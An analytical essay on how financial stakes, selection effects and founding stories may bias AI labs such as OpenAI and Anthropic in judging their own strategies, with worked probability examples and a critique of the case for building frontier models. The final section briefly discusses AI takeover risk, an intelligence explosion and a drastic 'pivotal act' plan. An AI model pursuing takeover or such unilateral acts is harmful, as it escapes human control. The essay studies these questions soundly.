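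But in 2017 the founders were also planning a company with shareholders because of the cost of computing power. In July, Brockman sent Musk a three-step path: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit that would combine research with hardware, and at some point a government project. On a call that September, Sutskever suggested describing the mission as minimizing existential risk "by building friendly AGI". That wording made building AGI part of the mission. OpenAI says the talks with Musk then failed because he demanded majority ownership and absolute control. He left in February 2018.

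In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Investors and employees could profit only up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. That October, Fortune (2019) reported Altman's prediction that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised.

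In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake, and the nonprofit kept control. Earlier that year, Altman had said the capped-profit structure made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant effort to build AGI.

In 2015 OpenAI's founders worried about how the need for a financial return would affect their decisions. The reasons they gave later were mostly about raising enough money. The profit cap responded to the original worry by limiting what anyone could gain, but OpenAI eventually replaced it. Each step was easy to defend given the one before. Someone told in 2015 that OpenAI would reach an $852 billion valuation and plan to sell shares to the public might have wondered whether it would still be the same project.

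Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Brockman's private journal became evidence in the case. In 2017 he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He also wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the judge quoted that passage when she sent the case to a jury in January 2026.

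OpenAI answered by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). They show that Brockman also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. His list of options put a for-profit first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something new third. According to OpenAI, he and Sutskever never told Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because that might have turned out to be untrue.

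In May 2026 Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. According to the Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026), he said that he received it in 2018, when commercial success was uncertain, that he took no part in the board's vote on it, and that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission". He also disclosed that he had owned shares in Cerebras, a chip startup, while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that he had argued for a merger with Cerebras. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, so no court has decided whether the founders betrayed the charity. Musk, who has his own interest in the matter because he owns a rival AI company, said he would appeal.

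Brockman's journal mixes thoughts about money, worry about Musk and moral scruples, sometimes within a few lines. Readers can't tell from it which of these decided the matter, and Brockman himself may not know. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each found passages that supported their case, much as the two sides did in the lawsuit experiment.

The strongest objection to blaming the founding story is that the founders' practical argument was right. Frontier AI cost many billions of dollars, and donors were not offering that much. If OpenAI had to be at the frontier to do any good, unbiased founders would have made much the same changes. Founding stories can also restrain people. Brockman had scruples about "stealing" a nonprofit only because OpenAI was founded as one, and ten years later the nonprofit still formally controls the company.

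### Revenue

A company that sells access to its models depends on having very good ones, because customers can switch. The revenue pays for the computers that train the next model, and investors value the company by how fast they expect revenue to grow. If the company delays a model for six months to study its dangers, everyone can see the cost in the accounts and the share price. The benefit is avoiding a catastrophe that might not have happened anyway. People who propose delays therefore have a much harder case to make than people who want to launch, even if the company doesn't punish them for it.

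Anthropic's stock listing in 2026 made this cost more visible. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price and $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, and the price has swung widely since. It has about 5,300 employees, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded it five years earlier. A fall of 10 percent from the offer price would wipe out $150 billion, much of it belonging to the people who decide what to launch. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

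The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* observes that shareholders can now press the company for profits. The listing also forced Anthropic to be more open about risks. Its filing for investors devoted 93 pages to them, including the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At the opening bell, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. He compared the speed that AI now makes possible to driving at 200 miles an hour, and suggested driving at 90. Keeping that promise when a rival is about to overtake Anthropic would be real evidence that revenue doesn't govern its strategy, but a few weeks after the listing, it's too early to know whether it will.

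*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its focus on safety as it grew. A spokesperson replied that, by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, Anthropic was creating a "race to the top", its term for using competition to get rivals to copy its safety practices. This reasoning makes the influence of revenue especially hard to detect. If commercial success is part of the theory of change, every new customer is both income for Anthropic and apparent evidence that the strategy works. The strategy may work that way, but its supporters would need evidence other than sales, such as a rival that adopted a costly safety practice because Anthropic had.

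Anthropic's plans to give money away are the main reason to doubt that revenue drives its strategy. It expects about a fifth of its stock to go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Its seven founders have said they will give away shares worth $112 billion at the offer price, 80 percent of what they hold. They would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, but greedy people don't usually promise to give away that much of their wealth.

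A pledge like this reduces what the founders stand to gain personally, but they still have a reason to care about the share price. Someone who plans to give $16 billion to good causes has a good reason to want it to grow to $20 billion. That reason may be harder to resist than greed because there is nothing shameful about it. Before it went public, Anthropic already had impatient investors, paying customers and a legal duty to weigh the public good against profit. The listing probably strengthened existing pressures more than it created new ones.

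### When nobody reasons badly

Funding, careers, founding stories and revenue could all affect how people think, but a selection effect alone can produce a lab that believes in its own strategy. An invented numerical example shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose founding a safety-focused lab has a true value of −1, where zero means it makes no difference and a negative number means it does harm. A thousand people with no stake in the answer consider founding one. Each estimates the value honestly, but the question is hard, so their estimates form a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds fall between −3 and +1. Everyone whose estimate is above zero founds a lab.

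Zero is half a standard deviation above the true value, and about 30.9 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. So about 309 people found a lab. The average estimate among them is

−1 + 2 × (0.352 ÷ 0.309) ≈ +1.3,

where 0.352 is the height of the standard bell curve half a standard deviation from its center. The 691 who decide against it have an average estimate of about −2.0. A journalist who interviewed all 309 founders would meet sincere, careful people who had independently reached the same conclusion. All of them would be wrong. Economists know a similar effect as the winner's curse: the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

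Now suppose the true value is +1, so founding a lab is a good idea. This time about 691 people found one, and their average estimate is about +2.0. They are right to go ahead, but they still think their labs do about twice as much good as they really do. So we can't tell from founders' enthusiasm whether labs help or harm, because founders are enthusiastic in both cases. It would be more useful to know how many people considered founding a lab and decided not to, but those people rarely announce their decision.

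If the thousand people had pooled their estimates before anyone acted, they would almost certainly have got an answer within 0.2 of the truth. But founders compare notes mainly with people who have already agreed to join them. People in the same field also read the same essays and talk to the same friends, so their errors are correlated, unlike those in the example, and pooling their views would help less.

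Hiring has the same filtering effect. The OpenAI employee calls selective hiring "very real" and says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Those who care a great deal and do join often become very stressed and leave.

Departures can also hide bad news. Suppose that after a year each of the 309 founders makes a second estimate, as honest and uncertain as the first, then averages the two and quits if the result is below zero. About 140 of them quit. If everyone had stayed, the group's average would have fallen from +1.3 to about +0.1, and the founders would have been close to discovering their mistake. Among those who remain, the average is still about +1.0, because many people who changed their minds have left. Coxon's departure had a similar, very small effect on Anthropic. This is one argument for staying, and it may be part of what he was unsure about at Stanford.

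Hiring doesn't always select for belief in the strategy. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, but a company that hires thousands of people quickly also gets many who just want an interesting job. At OpenAI, the employee guesses that the vast majority don't take extinction from AGI seriously, and that perhaps most don't really take AGI seriously either. Such people don't need to persuade themselves of the frontier argument, because they aren't worried about the risk it addresses.

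### Careful people in a careless company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* goes further and argues that a company can take a risk that nearly all its staff oppose. In its main example, a company must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, with no benefit to anyone, and the certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. Almost any employee would give up the market share. But a company that cares only about money can't lose more than everything it has, so the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it 10 percent of its value on average and the safe option costs 20 percent, so gambling is the better financial choice.

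The staff might still go along with this because an employee who refuses to help may lose her job to someone more willing, and the gamble then goes ahead with nearly the same odds. Each employee can reason this way and be nearly right, even though together they could have stopped it. Refusing still achieves something, according to the post, since the company loses time and gets a less skilled replacement. The people who continue because a competitor would otherwise move faster, as Coxon described, reason the same way about companies instead of colleagues.

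The post also suggests that a company can split up information. If recognizing a danger takes three facts and three separate teams each know one of them, nobody sees the danger. The OpenAI employee doubts that this explains much. He says teams in a big company fail to talk to each other by default, and getting them to talk often doesn't change what they do. He also says that people don't really get fired for worrying about extinction, though he can think of one arguable case with complicated circumstances. Usually, he says, they feel sidelined and decide to leave.

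He finds the allocation of promotions and resources more important. Both go to projects that are obviously useful to the company. A safety project gets a large boost if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product that millions already use. Work on the dangers of much more powerful future systems has a weaker claim to promotions and resources. This doesn't require cynical managers, since a company that ignored usefulness would waste money. But over several years it will change what the company means by safety research, and the company's theory of change will come to rely on the kind it has funded.

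The post presents these mechanisms as possibilities, and says the overall effect inside real companies might even be toward responsibility. One commenter suggests a more sympathetic explanation, that many employees accept a risky strategy because they think a less responsible company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt. That's a sensible reason if it's true, but the commenter worries that people at so many different AI companies believe it about their own. Like the twenty charities that each ranked their own program first, they can't all be right, even if they're all honest.

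## What a stake in a conclusion shows about its truth

A common criticism of AI companies goes from a stake straight to a verdict: a lab makes billions from frontier models, so naturally it thinks building them is safe, so nobody should believe it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. A careful version, about an organization with a plan for reducing AI risk, has four steps:

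1. The organization believes that its plan is the best one.
2. It would believe this even if it were false.
3. Its belief is therefore weak evidence that the plan is best.
4. Other people, and the organization itself, should therefore be less confident that it is.

*When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* follows the philosopher Guy Kahane in giving the standard form of debunking arguments: if we learn that we would believe something whether or not it was true, we should abandon the belief. For example, someone thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that she has a virus that makes people think so. Her conviction is then no evidence that sunlight is dangerous.

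A stake has a much weaker effect on belief than that virus. Kunda found that people need a plausible case before they can believe what they want to believe, so most leaders would give up a plan if the evidence against it became bad enough. The claim that they would believe in the plan even if it were false is therefore usually too strong if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that they are more likely than a disinterested judge to think the plan is the best one when it isn't. The larger that difference in likelihood, the less their belief is worth as evidence.

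### Showing that a judge is biased

A critic has to show that the leaders' situation makes mistakes likely, not just that they would have thought differently in another job. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* points out that someone raised by a tribe of flat-earthers would think the earth was flat, and that this is no reason for the rest of us to doubt that it's round.

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) argues against inferring that opponents are biased just because we think they are wrong and they are as clever and well informed as we are. Ballantyne's objection is that anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent, even one who knows far more. A critic who infers that a lab's leaders are biased because their plan is so obviously dangerous is relying on her original case against the plan, so she can't count their bias as further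 evidence against it.

A better method uses evidence that doesn't depend on who is right. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you attend a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct, since fathers rarely judge their own children impartially. But if he is also a professional contest judge specially trained to avoid favoritism, you can no longer assume that he is biased. A critic of an AI organization should likewise look for anything that might counteract its stake, such as the hostile experts whom the founders in the invented case paid to attack their plan.

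An organization's endorsement can be uninformative even when nobody in the organization is biased. In the example of the thousand would-be founders, everyone who founded a lab was enthusiastic about labs, regardless of whether labs helped or did harm.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if the leaders' belief is poor evidence for the plan, the plan may still be good. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and the regime introduced the first public smoking ban. When other countries considered bans decades later, the tobacco industry used this history to argue against them. The argument was bad because by then there was overwhelming evidence that smoking kills.

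Boudry thinks the fallacy's name misleads people, because the origin of a belief often does matter. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking the claim seriously because you had only his word for it, though it could still be true. Claims about smoking can be checked without taking a Nazi's word for them.

*Fallacy Files' Genetic Fallacy* makes a similar distinction between testimony and argument. A liar's argument may be good even though his testimony deserves little credit. AI organizations offer outsiders both. If a lab publishes a test that other researchers can repeat, those researchers can ignore who published it. But when the lab's chief executive says that a rival would have built the same model within six months, they mostly have to trust the executive's judgment. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong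 post, compares this to taking advice from a chess computer. We can't examine all the positions it has searched, so we trust its move because we know how it searches. For the same reason, an organization's stake matters most for its estimate of R₀, which nobody can check directly.

Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* why a bad origin doesn't make a belief false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but it is right about half the time. Its answer is probably wrong only if it gives more wrong answers than right ones, which Klement calls being anti-reliable. Wishful thinking is unreliable too, but Klement sees little reason to think it is anti-reliable. So the fact that an organization profits from a plan doesn't show that the plan is harmful. A critic would also need evidence that profitable plans in the AI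 industry tend to be harmful, which may be true.

Klement also describes a kind of argument that pointing to a stake can properly defeat. It holds that a claim must be true because its truth best explains why so many people believe it. A lab's defender might say that thousands of brilliant people who know these models better than anyone think it is right to build them, and that the best explanation is that they have seen something outsiders haven't. A critic can fairly answer that hiring, salaries and friendships explain the agreement at least as well. This answer defeats one argument for the lab's plan but doesn't affect the others.

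### How much an endorsement is worth

Suppose that, before anyone gives an opinion, there is a 0.3 chance that a plan is the best available. A disinterested judge endorses the plan with probability 0.8 if it is best and 0.2 if it isn't. An interested judge, who gains if people accept the plan, endorses it with probability 0.95 if it is best and 0.7 if it isn't.

In 1,000 cases like this, the plan would be best in 300. The disinterested judge would endorse it in 240 of those 300 and in 140 of the other 700. Of her 380 endorsements, 240 are correct, so her endorsement raises the chance that the plan is best from 0.3 to about 0.63. The interested judge would endorse it in 285 of the 300 and in 490 of the 700. Of his 775 endorsements, 285 are correct, so his endorsement raises the chance only to about 0.37.

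The table also includes a mildly interested judge and shows what happens when each judge declines to endorse the plan.

| Judge | Endorses if best | Endorses if not best | Chance after endorsement | Chance after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Mildly interested | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Interested | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The interested judge's endorsement still slightly raises the chance that the plan is the best one. If he endorsed every plan, the chance would stay at 0.3. It would fall below 0.3 only if he were less likely to endorse the best plan than a worse one. So someone who learns that an endorsement came from an interested judge should give up most of the confidence it gave her, but she shouldn't end up more doubtful than she was before she heard it.

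A refusal to endorse a plan is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a stake in the plan. The interested judge rejects the best plan only 5 percent of the time, so a plan he rejects is probably not the best. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves extra weight for this reason, although he wasn't refusing to endorse the company's existence.

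These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption behind the 0.7, that a stake makes a judge three and a half times as likely to endorse an inferior plan. The biases researchers have measured in other fields are mostly smaller, perhaps closer to those of the mildly interested judge, whose endorsement is still fairly strong evidence.

More endorsements strengthen the case for a conclusion only if they are independent. Five interested judges who each reached their own conclusion would together count for slightly more than one disinterested judge. Endorsements from a thousand employees who joined because they liked the plan, and who regularly talk to each other, count for far less than endorsements from a thousand independent judges.

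Evidence that outsiders can check does not weaken in this way. Suppose the lab publishes a test result that is four times as likely if its plan is best as if it isn't, and independent researchers replicate it. That result alone raises the chance that the plan is best from 0.3 to 0.63, and it would raise it by the same amount if a rival had published it.

A lab with a stake in a conclusion can choose which results to publish. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines someone unsure whether God exists who hears the case from a friendly Christian apologist. Even if she finds the arguments persuasive, she should discount them somewhat, because the apologist has probably picked the ones that favor belief. Similarly, someone who reads ten sound arguments for a lab's strategy on the lab's website should ask how many sound arguments an equally well-paid team could have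 found against it.

### When an organization doubts itself

It is harder to see why the organization should lower its own confidence, because its leaders can assess the arguments themselves and aren't relying on anyone's testimony. If the arguments are good, why should it matter that the leaders also benefit from the conclusion?

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses a well-known version of this problem. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position needn't worry,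 because if the evidence supports what their upbringing inclined them to believe, they can count themselves lucky.

Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video made half the participants misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that you must have been in the unaffected half because pets obviously do help. You would be using the belief in question to show that nothing had distorted it.

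Lab leaders would make the same mistake if they reasoned, "We profit from this plan, but it is the best one, so luckily our interests match the world's." To find out whether their stake has misled them, they have to set aside the arguments for the plan and ask how reliable people in their position usually are on questions like this.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful about this line of reasoning. According to Vavova, he argues that if we always needed independent proof of our own reliability, we would end up doubting nearly everything. Vavova agrees that requiring such proof asks too much and proposes a weaker rule, that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. The mere possibility of error isn't enough. In the invented experiment, the participants know there is a 50 percent chance that the cues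 affected them, while the experimenters have no such reason to suspect themselves.

Under Vavova's rule, a lab can't dismiss its critics by saying that everyone is biased. The evidence that stakes affect judgment, even among people who try to be impartial, gives the lab's leaders a specific reason to doubt their conclusions. Unlike Cohen, they know the direction of the likely error, but they don't know its size. Vavova offers no formula for how far to revise, and it's hard to see how there could be one.

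White also points out that the cause of a belief can be a good reason for it. For example, he thinks that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, someone who works at a frontier lab has a stake in its strategy but also learns things about the models that outsiders never see. She may not know whether the stake or what she has learned has influenced her more.

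A person with a stake in a conclusion can't easily find out by introspection whether it has biased her. Ballantyne compares people who may be biased to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet who might be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen ruins her judgment but leaves her feeling clear-headed, so she can't rule it out by rechecking her fuel calculations. She needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators tested this by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Once, onlookers let air back in because the two men inside had turned blue and could hardly stand. One of the men wrote an indignant note that "some bastard has turned tap", so he evidently felt fine.

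Doubt doesn't always require a change of plan. If an organization's confidence that its plan is best falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and no alternative has more than a 0.2 chance of being best, continuing may still be right. But the organization should do more to find out whether it is wrong and avoid steps that it can't undo. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) argues that irrelevant influences on a belief can do more than give people reason to drop it. In what he calls gray cases, they may give people reason to investigate further.

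### Suspicious convergence

The debunking argument is about how far to trust a judge. In his essay on suspicious convergence, Lewis also considers how likely the judge's claim was to begin with. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

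Lewis pictures each option as a dot on a graph, with one measure along the bottom and the other up the side. If the measures are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud. If they are perfectly correlated, the dots form a straight line, and the same option scores highest on both. Most pairs of measures are somewhere in between, so the dots form an ellipse, and an option that does well on one measure will probably do well on the other. But an ellipse is rounded at the end, so the dot farthest to the right is usually not the highest.

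The best option on one measure is often not the best on a related one, partly because people make trade-offs. Fast runners in the general population also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance also plays a part, because only one option can be the best on the first measure, while many others are nearly as good, and one of them will probably do better on the other factors that affect the second. For example, the fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players, even though a fast serve helps.

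Suppose an AI company could follow any of 20 plans. If profit had nothing to do with safety, the most profitable plan would have a 1 in 20 chance of also being the safest. Now suppose the two are related, so that the most profitable plan is five times as likely as any other plan to be the safest. Its chance is then 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21 percent. That plan is the best single guess, but the guess would still be wrong about four times out of five. An endorsement from the disinterested judge in the earlier example would raise the chance to 51 percent, and one from the interested judge to only 26 percent.

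So even if profit and safety are really correlated, the company's favorite plan is unlikely to be both the most profitable and the safest. Still, in this example, being the most profitable makes a plan much more likely to be the safest than it would otherwise be, so the convergence isn't evidence against the plan. People should be suspicious of a confident claim that it is the safest, because bias would easily explain that claim.

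Lewis is especially suspicious when someone learns something that ought to change their plans and it doesn't. One of his examples is people who support global poverty charities, become convinced that the far future matters far more than the present, and then conclude that those charities are the best way to improve the far future. They point out that aid has some long-run benefits and that trying to improve the far future directly is very speculative, but they usually don't show that the long-run effects of aid are any less speculative. Lewis makes a related point about people who defend animal welfare charities as a way to improve the far future. That aim should at least affect which projects they favor, yet they usually recommend the same ones that people recommend for the animals' sake alone.

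### When the match is innocent

Convergence is less surprising when there are few options. If the company in the example had only two possible plans, the more profitable one would have a 5 in 6 chance of being safer. Convergence is also less surprising when the measures are very closely related, such as speed over 100 meters and over 200 meters, or when a few options are so far ahead of the others that they may lead on every measure.

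There are far more ways to reduce AI risk than to run a frontier lab, and many of them are cheap. A lab could reasonably say that it has few options because only a plan that makes money can pay for frontier models, but this narrows the choice only if the lab has to be at the frontier. Plausibly, a few safety plans are also far better than the rest, as Lewis's third condition requires, but those plans would have to be the exceptionally profitable ones too.

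Weaker claims need less defense. Lewis finds it suspicious when people call veganism the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. He doesn't find it suspicious when someone calls it best for animals, generally better for health and the environment, worse for taste, and still the right choice overall. Similarly, a lab's claim that its business pays for a lot of useful safety research is much more believable than a claim that no other use of its talent and money would reduce risk as much.

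An organization may answer that the match is no coincidence because its founders looked for the best plan first and then built the organization to carry it out. Nobody is suspicious of a fire department for thinking that fire engines are a good way to put out fires. This is a good reply if the founders really did choose in that order. Lewis expects Oliver to reply similarly that he committed himself to opera only after honestly judging it best. Lewis thinks that many, perhaps most, such claims are mistaken, but that it is hard to tell which ones.

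Founders can search honestly for the best plan and still all be wrong. Their search also becomes weaker evidence for the plan as the organization ages. Suppose the founders did choose the best plan, and that in any two-year period a plan has an 80 percent chance of staying best. The chance that it stays best for ten years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Organizations do change their plans, as OpenAI has done several times, but the founders' original search is not evidence for a plan adopted later.

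Lewis suggests comparing people who loved opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about welfare first. If the first group is more likely to call opera best for human welfare, then one of the groups is probably biased. Researchers could make the same comparison at AI companies, between staff who had studied AI risk before they joined and staff who took an interest in it afterward. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the staff who had already studied the risk chose to join knowing about it.

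Insiders may also agree with one another because they know more. Lewis proposes testing this by checking whether insiders do better than outsiders on related questions, for example by predicting how expert opinion will change. OpenAI's founders would pass such a test on computing power, but that gives little reason to trust their judgment on whether the world is safer because they built AI.

An organization and a donor are sometimes answering different questions. A charity that has spent five years learning to run fellowships may be right that running another one is the best thing it can do with its staff and contacts. A donor who could give to any charity isn't limited to that staff and those contacts, so the charity can be right even if the donor should give to someone else.

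Some people who seem to believe a conclusion are only arguing for it as part of their job. In a comment on Lewis's essay, the head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, said she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. People assumed she favored fighting extreme poverty and kept asking her to defend it, so a listener could easily have mistaken her best case for her opinion. She added that people who always argue for one view can end up believing it more than they otherwise would.

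Lewis warns against accusing people of bias too freely, because they can easily return the accusation. Oliver can always reply that Eleanor's idea of human welfare is too narrow to include opera. Lewis recommends assuming good faith and arguing about the merits, even with people who probably are biased, since they may still know something useful. He admits that he has made suspicious arguments for global poverty charities himself. He couldn't think of good examples from work on the far future, which is where effective altruists usually place AI risk, and says this is probably due to his own bias or to a selection effect. A charity whose AI safety fellowship comes first in its own survey would be a good example.

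## The argument that safety-focused labs must build frontier models

According to the frontier argument, a company worried about AI lowers the risk by building some of the most capable AI itself. If the argument is right, the models Anthropic sells also make the world safer. This is a suspicious convergence on a very large scale, but the argument could still be sound. It depends on six premises, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

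### How its supporters put it

Dario Amodei began working on AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research. He soon saw the dangers too, and wondered whether to work in the field at all. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that people asked whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He came to think that the chance depended on the builders, because a model is less dangerous if its developers test their safeguards, look inside it to see what it is doing, and hold it back when something looks wrong. So a careful company could lower the risk from its own models and influence how everyone else built theirs.

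Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out of AI development means either humanity loses the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers end up with it. But he also considers building it too fast reckless, so he says Anthropic looked for "a middle way".

That middle way is the race to the top, in which competition pushes rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Rivals can adopt its techniques once it publishes them. Its responsible practices attract the best recruits, so rivals have to match those practices, and its public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

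Some people think this rush is Anthropic's real plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behavior that it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. Anthropic would then pause and use up its lead over rivals on alignment research. Next it would complete an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, and gamble on a pivotal act, a drastic step meant to end the danger from everyone else's AI.

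In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends something similar as a backup plan in case governments never agree on a global pause. He proposes that the leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, just before a less careful rival caught up. This is a different theory of change from setting an example, because it requires a lead, while a company can set an example from second place.

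The argument predates the current race. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic predicted that AI could have an enormous impact, perhaps within a decade, but admitted that almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". That year, co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models".

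OpenAI made its own version of this argument in its 2018 charter, where it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. Sutskever's 2017 wording of the mission had already suggested this view.

Amodei also cares about how AI could benefit people. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives such benefits enough weight might want Anthropic to build frontier models even if doing so slightly raised the risk of catastrophe. That view may be reasonable, but it differs from the frontier argument, which is that building them lowers the risk.

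### Six premises

| Premise | What the lab gains if people believe it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this lab does. | Less blame for the danger | Forecasters can check the timing, but nobody can observe a world without the lab |
| 2. The most useful safety research needs frontier models. | A safety reason to build the models it sells | Outside researchers, by trying the same work on weaker models |
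| 3. A company at the frontier can raise rivals' standards and influence law. | A safety reason to grow, and the ear of lawmakers | Rivals' staff and the people who draft laws |
| 4. This lab will stay more careful than its rivals as its stakes grow. | Trust, and perhaps lighter rules | Evaluators with access to several labs |
| 5. The speed-up it causes does less harm than the rest of its work does good. | Freedom to release its best models | Rivals could partly check it, if they recorded why they moved their launch dates |
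| 6. No available alternative does better. | A reason to keep going | Well-informed people whose jobs don't depend on the answer |

The argument needs only one of its two premises about research and influence to hold, but it needs all of the other four. For example, someone who thinks outsiders could do the research just as well may still accept the argument because of the lab's influence on rivals.

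The two routes also justify different kinds of companies. A lab that needed frontier models only for research could keep them to itself, if it could find someone to pay for them. Influencing rivals requires customers, recruits and a reputation, so that route justifies far more of what Anthropic does.

### Would someone else build it?

The evidence that very powerful AI is coming soon has become much stronger. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and many people revised their forecasts. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, the intelligence explosion now happens in 2027 in the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people have revised too far, and advises preparing for the possibility that the world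 will still look mostly normal in 2029.

But METR's evidence came from inside Anthropic. It shows how fast AI is advancing while Anthropic competes, and is of very little use for predicting what would happen without Anthropic.

The best reason to think other labs would carry on is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also building frontier models, and neither seems likely to close because a competitor did. Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training models it couldn't make safe enough. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* reports the company's explanation that if one developer paused to add safeguards and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

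This reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out when other developers would get there. Suppose that without Anthropic the same AI would arrive 18 months later. The premise would still be true, but the delay could matter enormously. Amodei himself writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He observes that AI company leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and says their excuse for building it is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't confident about what is right in such dire circumstances, but he is confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on an even greater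 responsibility to do everything in their power to change those circumstances.

On this view, whether the first premise is true depends partly on the people who rely on it. If the heads of the leading companies all told governments plainly that they were afraid and wanted someone to stop the race, it might become easier to stop. Soares doesn't think Amodei is doing this. He cites a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic.

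Amodei could reply that he is trying to change the circumstances. He has asked for a lot more than most chief executives have. In his September essay, he called for democratic governments and companies to limit the rate of progress together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. In November, after Soares's post, he proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

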